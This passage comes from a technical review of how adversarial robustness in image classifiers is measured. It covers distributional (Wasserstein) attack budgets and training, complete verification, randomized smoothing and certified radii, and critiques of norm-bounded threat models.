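| A, 8 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B, 8 | 40% | 16.4% | 7.0% |

The fraction of an input can represent an attacker who alters that input eight times out of nine. The strategy splits at most one input, so the fraction makes little difference with 10,000 test images.

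At a budget of 8, A has the better fixed-budget score, but B does better on both distributional scores. Five of A's inputs are at a distance of 9, just beyond the fixed budget. An attacker who can spread the budget over the data easily reaches them by using smaller perturbations on closer inputs. A model therefore gains little on the distributional scores if its boundary moves just past a customary threshold.

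The score also changes more smoothly. Raising B's three distances of 7 to 8.1 adds 30 points to its robust accuracy at a fixed budget of 8, but raises its distributional score at an average budget of 4 and $p = 1$ only from 33.3% to 36.1%. Raising B's largest distance from 20 to 200 doesn't change this distributional score, because the attacker runs out of budget before reaching that input.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright connect the worst case with conditional value at risk, which here is the average of the smallest distances. For $p = 1$, an attacker who wants to raise the error rate to a fraction $\rho$ needs an average budget of $\rho$ times the mean of the smallest fraction $\rho$ of distances. The smallest half of A's distances average 2.8, so an average budget of 1.4 is enough to break half the inputs. For B, the smallest half average 5, so the attacker needs 2.5. To break every input, the attacker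 needs the mean distance, which is 5.9 for A and 9.4 for B.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved that, for very small budgets, the best classifier by this measure is, among those with the fewest ordinary errors, one whose most vulnerable correctly classified input is farthest from being misclassified. Under a fixed perturbation budget, increasing this distance doesn't improve the score once every input is safe.

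### Attacking through gradients

Real networks do not come with a list of exact distances. In 2023, Bai and colleagues instead used a first-order formula for the worst-case average loss $V(\varepsilon)$, which is accurate when the budget is small:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx V(0) + \varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

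The starred norm measures how fast the loss can rise per unit of change. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Suppose two images have gradient norms of 1 and 7. Under a fixed budget, $q = 1$ and the average loss rises by $4\varepsilon$. With $p = 2$, $q$ is also 2, and the attacker moves each image in proportion to its gradient norm, by $0.2\varepsilon$ and $1.4\varepsilon$. The average loss then rises by $5\varepsilon$. A distributional version of PGD repeats such steps and projects the whole altered test set back inside the Wasserstein budget after each one. At $p = \infty$ with $\ell_\infty$ changes, it is the same as ordinary PGD.

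The choice of loss mattered a great deal because cross-entropy and the DLR loss from AutoAttack can keep rising after an image is misclassified, so the attacker wastes budget on it. Bai and colleagues introduced a rectified DLR loss, which is zero for every misclassified image. The table shows the average accuracy of leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, with AutoAttack at a fixed budget and the other three attacks at $p = 2$.

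| Norm and budget | AutoAttack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Rectified DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

With the plain DLR loss, the shared-budget attacks did worse than AutoAttack in both norms. A perfect attacker with a shared budget can never do worse than one with a fixed budget, so the models' high accuracy under these attacks was due to poor attacks.

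Bai and colleagues also used the formula to estimate a lower limit on accuracy without running a full attack. For a batch of 100 images, computing this limit and a matching upper limit took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds, depending on the architecture, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. The estimate is reliable only for small budgets. At a fixed budget of 8/255, the estimated lower limit for some networks was above their measured accuracy under attack.

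### Finding errors, then dividing the budget

An attack that follows gradients can spend budget on images that remain correctly classified at the end. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, a paper they have since revised, avoid this by splitting the attack into two stages:

1. For each correctly classified image, they search for a nearby error. They take steps of $\varepsilon/4$ towards each of several leading rival classes, stopping after 16 steps or when the label changes. They then repeatedly halve the gap between the last correct point and the first wrong one, and keep the nearest error found.
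2. They divide the budget between the images to cause as many errors as possible. With one error per image, this is the knapsack calculation. If other attacks supply several candidates per image, it becomes a slightly larger linear program.

The first stage is a simple minimum-norm attack, which other attacks can replace. Le and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 networks, four CIFAR-100 networks and four ImageNet networks under $\ell_\infty$ changes at the usual budgets. With $p = 2$, their own search gave the lowest accuracy on every network except a conventionally trained one, where it tied at zero. Accuracy under their search averaged 29.5% on CIFAR-10, 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 17.7% on ImageNet, between 4 and 7 points below the next-best search method.

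With $p = 1$, it was again best on average for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it left 2.8% of predictions correct, while another method left 2.4%. This is probably because 16 steps of $\varepsilon/4$ reach no further than four times the budget. The attacker cannot break an image that has no error within that range, however much budget is left.

The second stage also improves older attacks. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the attack from Bai and colleagues left 46.71% of predictions correct at $p = 2$. Le and colleagues added a second run at four times the budget, moved the misclassified images closer to the originals by repeated halving, and then divided the budget again. This lowered accuracy to 31.42%.

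The next table gives the lowest accuracy of five of the CIFAR-10 networks under the attacks that were tested on all 18 networks. WRN stands for WideResNet, and the numbers after it are the network's depth and width.

| Network | No attack | Fixed budget | $p = 2$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.72% | 39.47% | 25.74% |
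| Cui and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.84% | 35.17% | 22.12% |
| Xu and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 93.69% | 65.84% | 40.76% | 27.69% |
| Conventionally trained, WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The network from Xu and colleagues trails five others at the fixed budget, but only one at $p = 2$ and at $p = 1$. The network from Cui and colleagues, which has the same architecture, is 2 points more accurate at the fixed budget but more than 5 points less accurate under both distributional budgets. This is the same kind of reversal as between models A and B at a budget of 8. The true accuracies may be lower than those reported.

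### Training against a shared budget

Sinha and colleagues avoided setting a budget during training and gave the attacker a price instead. For each training input $x$, the attacker looks for the altered input $x'$ that maximises

$$L(\theta, x', y) - \gamma\, c(x', x)$$

where $c$ is typically a squared distance and $\gamma$ is the price per unit. If the loss is smooth and the price is high enough, this expression has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. Ordinary PGD has no such assurance. Sinha and colleagues could therefore prove that training converges and calculate an upper limit on the worst-case loss. Their guarantees cover small to moderate changes and need smooth activation functions, which rules out the common ReLU.

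Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, object that a given weight on perturbation size corresponds to some budget, but not necessarily the one the trainer wants. They start instead from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when an attack changes the network's output. They replace the fixed-budget attack in that penalty with a distributional one at $p = 2$.

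A shared budget is hard to use in training because networks learn from small batches, while the right division of the budget depends on every training image and changes after each update. Bai and colleagues estimate the overall gradient size from a random 10% of the training set, then give each batch a budget in proportion to its own gradients. The attack uses the rectified loss, but the parameter update uses cross-entropy because the rectified loss is flat on misclassified images, so the network would learn nothing from them.

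They used the method to fine-tune five networks from RobustBench for up to 20 passes through the original CIFAR-10 training images. The first two had been trained only on those images, and the other three had also been trained on extra or synthetic data. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Network | No attack | Fixed budget | $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES network | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
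| Chen and Lee | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui and colleagues | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

All five networks improved at $p = 2$, but the three trained on more data lost some robustness at the fixed budget. Bai and colleagues do not expect the method to help every network. They suggest that training from scratch against both kinds of attack might avoid the loss, but this would take much more computation. Sampling 10% of the training set would also be impractical for the last two networks, which were trained on 20 million synthetic images.

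The gains were measured with a 20-step version of the 2023 attack, which is also the attack used in training. Before fine-tuning, the last two networks had accuracies of 53.16% and 52.14% under this attack, but only 35.17% and 34.73% under the newer attack from Le and colleagues. Gains of 4 to 5 points are small compared with that gap of more than 17 points, and they might not hold under the newer attack.

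### When the loss gives the wrong ranking

Distributional training usually minimises a worst-case loss such as cross-entropy, on the assumption that a lower loss means fewer errors. Le and colleagues proved that this assumption can fail even if the worst case is computed exactly. Worst-case loss and worst-case error rank every pair of classifiers the same way, for every data set and budget, only if the loss has one value for all correct predictions of a label and a higher value for all wrong ones, with the same gap for every label. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition because it depends on how confident the prediction is.

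A classifier can have a better worst-case loss than another and still have lower robust accuracy. Suppose there are ten classes and two classifiers whose probabilities below hold for every input, so an attacker can't change them. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.11 and each other label about 0.099. Its robust accuracy is 100% and its cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51, so its robust accuracy is 0%, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71.

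A second theorem shows that, at every positive budget, a classifier with perfect robust accuracy can have a worse score than one with robust accuracy close to zero. This holds for cross-entropy, the DLR loss and several other common losses. Both theorems cover $p = \infty$, so the problem also applies to ordinary adversarial training.

The theorems show that reversals can happen, but not how often. Le and colleagues compared one ResNet-18 with eight other CIFAR-10 networks on the full test set. They report a reversal for one of the eight at all three values of $p$. That network had higher accuracy under attack than the ResNet-18 but also higher cross-entropy. They also produced a reversal for all eight pairs, but only by choosing a single suitable image for each. They advise using these losses to search for errors, but counting actual misclassifications when dividing the budget.

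### Who could spend the budget this way?

Few attackers could work out how best to spread a perturbation budget over the data. The threat model of Bai and colleagues gives the attacker perfect knowledge of both the network and the data distribution. Without knowing which other inputs are coming, an attacker cannot tell whether causing an error on the current one is worth the share of the budget it would use. A fixed budget for each input better describes a setting where images arrive one at a time and a person or a filter checks each of them, because leaving one image untouched does not make a large change to the next any less visible.

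A shared budget makes more sense for an attacker who alters a whole dataset at once and faces a limit on the total change. For example, a fraudster might have to pay for each adjustment to a batch of transactions, or a defender might monitor only the average drift of incoming data. Such cases are possible, but they are much narrower than the usual image attack.

The usual justification for 8/255 is that such small changes leave an image's true label the same, but this also fails when the budget is shared across images. With $p = 1$ and an average of 8/255, an attacker may move one image in ten by 80/255, ten times the change that the justification covers. With $p = 2$, the attacker could move one image in ten by 25/255, or one in a hundred by 80/255.

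A separate cap on each image would solve this, but it can make the shared budget irrelevant. If no input in the ten-input example may move by more than 8, an average budget of 4 with $p = 1$ is enough to cause every error possible under that cap. The scores are then 50% for A and 40% for B, the same as with a fixed budget of 8.

### Changes in the data and unseen examples

The case is stronger when the data change without an attacker. A new camera or a different hospital may alter most inputs slightly and a few a lot, which an average describes better than a strict limit on each input. Sinha and colleagues wanted robustness to such shifts as well as to attacks. They preferred Wasserstein distances to f-divergences, another common family, because a small Wasserstein change can produce inputs that were not in the original data. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained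 Data Perturbations* (2026) proposes stress tests of this kind for image and tabular models, to complement attacks on single inputs.

Even here, the measure fits only partly. If labels can't change, the share of each class has to stay the same, so the measure excludes shifts such as a clinic starting to see more patients with a rare disease. For the shifts it includes, it reports the worst case, which is very pessimistic because a new camera is unlikely to alter exactly the most vulnerable images in the most harmful directions.

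Another argument for spreading the budget over the data is that it links the worst-case loss on the training set to the loss on new data. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, Staib and Jegelka point out that adversarial training guards against changes to the training inputs, but its effect on changes to unseen test inputs is harder to reason about. If the Wasserstein distance between the training set and the true distribution it was sampled from is at most $\varepsilon$, the true distribution is one of those the worst case covers. The worst-case loss on the training set is then an upper limit on the average loss on new data.

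For $N$ training examples with $n$ values each, Bai and colleagues use a known limit on the expected distance between the sample and the true distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_p(\hat{P}, P)\big] \le K N^{-1/n}$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the training sample, $P$ is the true distribution, and $K$ depends on $p$ and $n$. In one dimension, doubling the number of examples halves the limit. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions, and $50{,}000^{-1/3072}$ is about 0.996, so using all 50,000 images lowers the limit by less than half a per cent compared with using a single image. Halving the limit would take about $10^{925}$ times as many images.

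The matching probability statement has the same problem. The chance that the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $K\exp(-KN\varepsilon^n)$, and for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the factor $\varepsilon^n$ is about $10^{-4619}$. Unless the constant $K$ is extremely large, the exponential is practically 1 and the guarantee is useless. Real images probably occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the true distance may shrink much faster than the formula implies. Bai and colleagues mention a result by Rui Gao that avoids the dependence on dimension under further assumptions about the loss and the data. They leave experimental tests of their own guarantees to future work.

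## The case for guarantees: certified distances

Attacks and random sampling can find errors, but failing to find any does not prove that none exist. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that for most defended networks, the most anyone can say about a prediction is that a specific attack failed to change it. On this view, showing that an input is safe requires a proof.

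A certified radius is a distance within which a proof guarantees that the prediction cannot change. For a correctly classified input, it bounds the minimal distance from below, while a successful attack bounds it from above:

$$\text{certified radius} \;\le\; d(x) \;\le\; \text{size of the smallest harmful change found}$$

If a proof covers every change up to 6/255 and an attack succeeds at 9/255, the nearest error is between those two distances. The input is safe at a budget of 5/255 and unsafe at 10/255, but whether it is safe at 8/255 is unknown. The same ordering holds for a test set. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$, is never higher than robust accuracy, which is never higher than accuracy under attack.

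### Complete verification

To check an input at a budget $\varepsilon$, a verifier looks for the worst margin between the correct label and any other:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\; \min_{c \neq y}\; \big[f_y(x+\delta) - f_c(x+\delta)\big]$$

If this minimum is positive, no allowed change causes an error. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the minimum. A positive bound proves the input safe, but a negative one doesn't show whether an allowed change can cause an error. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time and memory.

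A tiny network shows the difference. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose an attacker can move a single input $x$ anywhere between −1 and 1, and the margin is $1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −0.5, which doesn't prove the input safe. This limit is too low because the two units can never both be positive. Branch and bound, the method behind most modern complete verifiers, splits the problem at $x = 0$. One of the units is zero in each half, so the limit rises to 0.5 and the input is provably safe. Each additional unit that could be either positive or zero can double the number of cases.

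Each verifier run gives a yes-or-no result for one budget, so finding a distance takes several runs. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) search for each input's critical ε, the largest budget at which the prediction provably stays correct. This equals the minimal distance, up to the resolution of the search. For their first networks, they ran a binary search over a grid of 200 $\ell_\infty$ budgets between 0.001 and 0.399, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

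Verification times are unpredictable, and some runs exceeded the one-hour limit, so Bosman and colleagues ran two budgets at a time. A proof of robustness at the larger budget also holds at the smaller one, and an adversarial example found at the smaller budget also counts at the larger one, so either result allowed them to cancel the other run. This cut the average waiting time per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9. When runs between the largest budget proven robust and the smallest with a known adversarial example gave no result, they recorded the proven budget, which is still a valid lower limit.

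### The distribution of critical ε

Bosman and colleagues first measured 12 conventionally trained, fully connected MNIST networks, each on up to 100 training images and 100 test images, leaving out images that the network misclassified without any perturbation. As with robustness curves, the networks' ranking depended on the budget. At a budget of 0.012, one network was correct on 100% of the training images and another on 93%, but at 0.04 the first was correct on 49% and the second on 66%.

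For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. If the distances do follow this distribution, two numbers estimated from a small sample can describe a network's whole curve. The evidence is weak, however. A test on 100 images can easily miss a moderate departure from the log-normal shape, and when Bosman and colleagues tried 400 other images on five of the networks, the fit no longer passed. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples of discrete data. The log-normal shape may also be only an approximation, and most of the adversarially trained networks they studied later did not follow it.

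An image's critical ε, its distance to the nearest error, depends partly on the image and partly on the network. The rank correlation of critical ε between two networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that both networks order the images identically. For individual pairs of networks, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.82. A list of "hard" images from one model therefore doesn't reliably predict which images will be hard for another.

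Verifying these small networks took about 3.5 hours of processor time per image. In these test-set results, the verifier often failed completely on larger and adversarially trained networks.

| Data set and network | Training | Images with no answer at any budget | Images with failed runs near the boundary | Average gap between proof and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 0% | 19% | 0.003 |
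| MNIST, fully connected | PGD | 0% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | PGD | 0% | 85% | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Ordinary | 30% | 44% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | PGD | 62% | 30% | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | PGD | 47% | 51% | 0.046 |

The gap in the last row is about 12/255, wider than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and it covers only the images for which the verifier reached an answer. Bosman and colleagues conclude that complete verification still takes too much computation to give reliable distributions for CIFAR-10.

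The gap depends on how a network is trained as well as on its size. For a small convolutional MNIST network, the average gap was 0.012 after ordinary training, 0.037 after adversarial training, and 0.006 after training with DiffAI, whose training loss includes bounds like those a verifier computes.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network at all. They build a new classifier $g$ from an existing one $f$: for any input, $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added. To certify an image, their procedure works as follows:

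1. Classify 100 noisy copies with $f$ and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit $p$ on the label's true probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the label with a certified $\ell_2$ radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

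Otherwise, the procedure abstains. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof asks how much damage a change $\delta$ could do to the vote. It moves the centre of the noise, and $p$ is all that is known about $f$. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability $p$ around the original image, the one that loses most votes after the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Even then, the label keeps a probability of

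$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, a change of size 0.5 leaves the label with at least 91% of the vote. This is the flat-boundary formula that Ford and colleagues used to predict distances. There it was an approximation for an ordinary network. Here the flat boundary is the worst possible case, so the formula gives a guarantee, though only for $g$.

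Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about $f$. Earlier guarantees for smoothing, the first of which was based on differential privacy, were provably smaller than they could have been.

The certified radius can be larger when the probability of the runner-up label is also known. If the top two labels have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that this version can certify an image even when no label has a majority. With $\sigma = 0.5$, probabilities of 0.45 and 0.20 give a radius of 0.18, while the simpler formula can't certify the image at all.

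Smoothing works with a network of any size or design, which made it the first certified defence to work on full-size ImageNet images. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Certification is slow because it runs the network many times, and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card.

### Average certified radius

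Papers on smoothing often summarise a model by its average certified radius, the certified counterpart of the mean minimal distance:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

The average certified radius counts images that the model gets wrong or abstains on as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using this metric.

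Their main objection is that a few easy images can dominate the average. With 100,000 samples and a 0.1% error probability, the highest possible limit is $p = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, reached when every noisy copy gets the same label. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the largest radius is therefore about 1.91. A model that certifies three of ten images at this radius and fails on the other seven has an average of 0.57. This is higher than the average for a model that certifies all ten at $p = 0.84$, which gives a radius of 0.50 on each.

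The radius increases most steeply when $p$ is near 1. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases the radius about as much as raising $p$ from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Raising $p$ has no effect on the radius while $p$ stays below one half.

The ranking can also depend on how many samples the evaluator draws. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a data set split equally between two classes, with $\sigma = 1$. One always predicts the same class, and the other gives the correct label with probability 0.9 on every input.

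| Samples per image | Always the same class | Correct label with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 samples, the constant classifier stays ahead, and with enough samples its average certified radius can be as large as anyone likes.

Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences and found ten that customised the base model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten based that claim on average certified radius and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

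To test whether neglecting hard images was enough to raise the score, they changed ordinary noise training in three ways. They discarded images that the model often got wrong in noise, trained more often on images with large radii, and searched for noise that still caused errors on easy images. The table compares the result with ordinary noise training and the strongest earlier method, CAT-RS, on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

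| Training | ACR | Certified at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Neglecting hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The new method has the highest average but the lowest accuracy at small radii. It does certify far more images at large radii than ordinary noise training, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress there. But the average doesn't show that this progress reduced accuracy at small radii.

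They propose two replacements. When everyone uses the same number of samples and error probability, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing $\sigma$ separately for each. For example, ordinary noise training certifies more images at a radius of 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.25$ (50.0%) than with $\sigma = 0.5$, but with $\sigma = 0.25$ it can't certify any at a radius of 1.0. When sampling settings differ, they recommend reporting the distribution of the top label's probability over the test images, estimated from a large sample. One model is then clearly better than another if, for every $p$ from 0.5 to 1, the top label's probability is above $p$ on a larger share of images.

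Neither replacement always ranks one model above the other. In the ten-image example, one model has more images above 0.8 and the other has more above 0.9, so which model is better depends on which radii matter. A single number is convenient, which may be why *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still reports average certified radius, alongside certified accuracy at a series of radii.

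### How far proofs lag behind attacks

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The highest is 40.39%, for a specialised architecture called SortNet. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack in *VanillaBench* is 75.28%, about 35 points higher.

Loose proofs may not fully explain this gap, because the networks also differ. Melis and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. In each pair, they trained the teacher adversarially and trained the student to match the teacher's predictions while keeping the student's worst-case margins, calculated by interval arithmetic, favourable.

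| Budget | Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, the student's certified accuracy is within one point of its accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. The teacher's certified accuracy is zero because of the verifier's limits. The verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds each. Making the student easy to verify lowered its accuracy under attack by about 5 points and its ordinary accuracy by 20. Most of the 35-point gap is the difference between this small teacher, at 42%, and the much larger networks at the top of the leaderboard, which nobody can yet verify.

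Another approach limits how fast a network's output can change. If a two-class score $f(x)$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance, no input change smaller than $|f(x)|/K$ can flip the prediction. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a valid $K$, but it is often too large to guarantee a useful distance. For example, ten layers with a limit of 2 each give $K = 1{,}024$. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead builds networks from operations that never increase distances, so $K$ is 1 at any depth, and scales this design to two billion parameters. Its guarantees involve no sampling and no chance of error.

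With synthetic training data, their best CIFAR-10 network is 92.7% accurate without attack and certifiably correct on 55.8% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). The best accuracy under attack in *VanillaBench* is 87.28%, at a slightly larger budget of 0.5.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues certify 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. Smoothing does much better at the larger radius. Sun and colleagues list a smoothing method that certifies 44.0% of images there, with a small chance of error. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that the smoothing methods that still lead on ImageNet first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and take 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own method.

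The best ImageNet accuracy under attack, 62.12%, is for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, so it is not comparable with these certified $\ell_2$ figures.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate in one norm usually guarantees little in another. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1 guarantees safety against $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, because an attacker can change all $n$ input values at once. This is about 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.66/255 for a 224 × 224 colour image, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A rotation or a change of lighting can easily exceed the certified limits in both norms.

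A certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within the certified radius, but not that the label is correct. Researchers can check whether it is correct on a test set. In deployment, where the true label is usually unknown, a wrong prediction may have a large certified radius.

With smoothing, a 0.1% error probability per image means that up to ten false certificates can be expected among 10,000 images. The guarantee also applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, whereas everyday predictions use a small sample. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can make the classifier abstain, even within the certified radius, by pushing the vote close to a tie.

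Smoothing certifies a different classifier from the original. On ImageNet, the ordinary accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed models fell from 67% to 44% as the noise level $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 1. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) traces part of the problem to the shape of the classes. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 on a line and another class occupies the rest. With $\sigma = 1$, the midpoint keeps its label in 68% of noisy copies. With $\sigma = 2$, it keeps its label in only 38%, so the smoothed classifier assigns the whole line to the other class.

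## The case against norm budgets: what should count as a small change

Robust accuracy, minimal distance, adversarial sparsity, Wasserstein budgets and certified radii all use a norm to measure the size of a change, which assumes that two changes of equal size are equally harmless. Critics of norm budgets reject that assumption. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but is usually a large change in every $\ell_p$ norm. A change to what a picture shows can also be as small in norm as imperceptible noise. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an $\ell_2$ size of 19, and found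 that random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a norm budget. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a compelling example.

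People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match have to get past a copyright filter, but their viewers will put up with cropping or a re-filmed television screen. Spammers who hide an advertisement in an image draw the image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief can show a stolen phone's face-recognition camera anything. Defence papers often cite a subtly altered stop sign that misleads a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

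To show how little a norm budget covers, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, which was trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. They altered only background pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across each digit in a random direction, which requires no access to the network's parameters. The median number of tries before an error was six.

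An attacker can even submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on unmodified images. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended network outperformed an undefended one only if attackers who followed the assumed rules were present at least 7.1% of the time.

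These objections apply to research that claims to make systems secure. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other reasons to study small changes, such as understanding how networks generalise.

### Changes that alter the correct label

A norm budget can also be wrong on its own terms. If the budget is large enough, some allowed changes turn the image into a member of another class. A model that notices this and changes its answer is right, but robust accuracy counts it as a failure. Tramèr and colleagues call such a change a class-changing perturbation. For each input, they ask how small one can be:

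$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathcal{O}(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ and } \ \mathcal{O}(x+\delta) \neq \bot$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the label that people would give, $y$ is the original label, and $\bot$ means that the image no longer shows any of the classes. An invariance-based adversarial example changes the correct label without changing the model's answer, whereas the usual kind changes the model's answer without changing the correct label.

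Often no budget avoids both kinds of error. In one MNIST image, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Suppose moving the same 3 slightly to the left changes 60 pixels. An $\ell_0$ budget below 20 excludes the shift, while a budget of 60 includes it but also requires the model to classify the 5 as a 3. A perfect distance measure would avoid both errors, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify an image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

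To find class-changing perturbations, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST digit and searched the training set for the closest image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original digit towards that image within the budget. For $\ell_0$, they also divided the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels and kept only the clusters needed to change the digit. One researcher altered further images by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

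| Attack | Share of images whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, automated (26 pixels on average) | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
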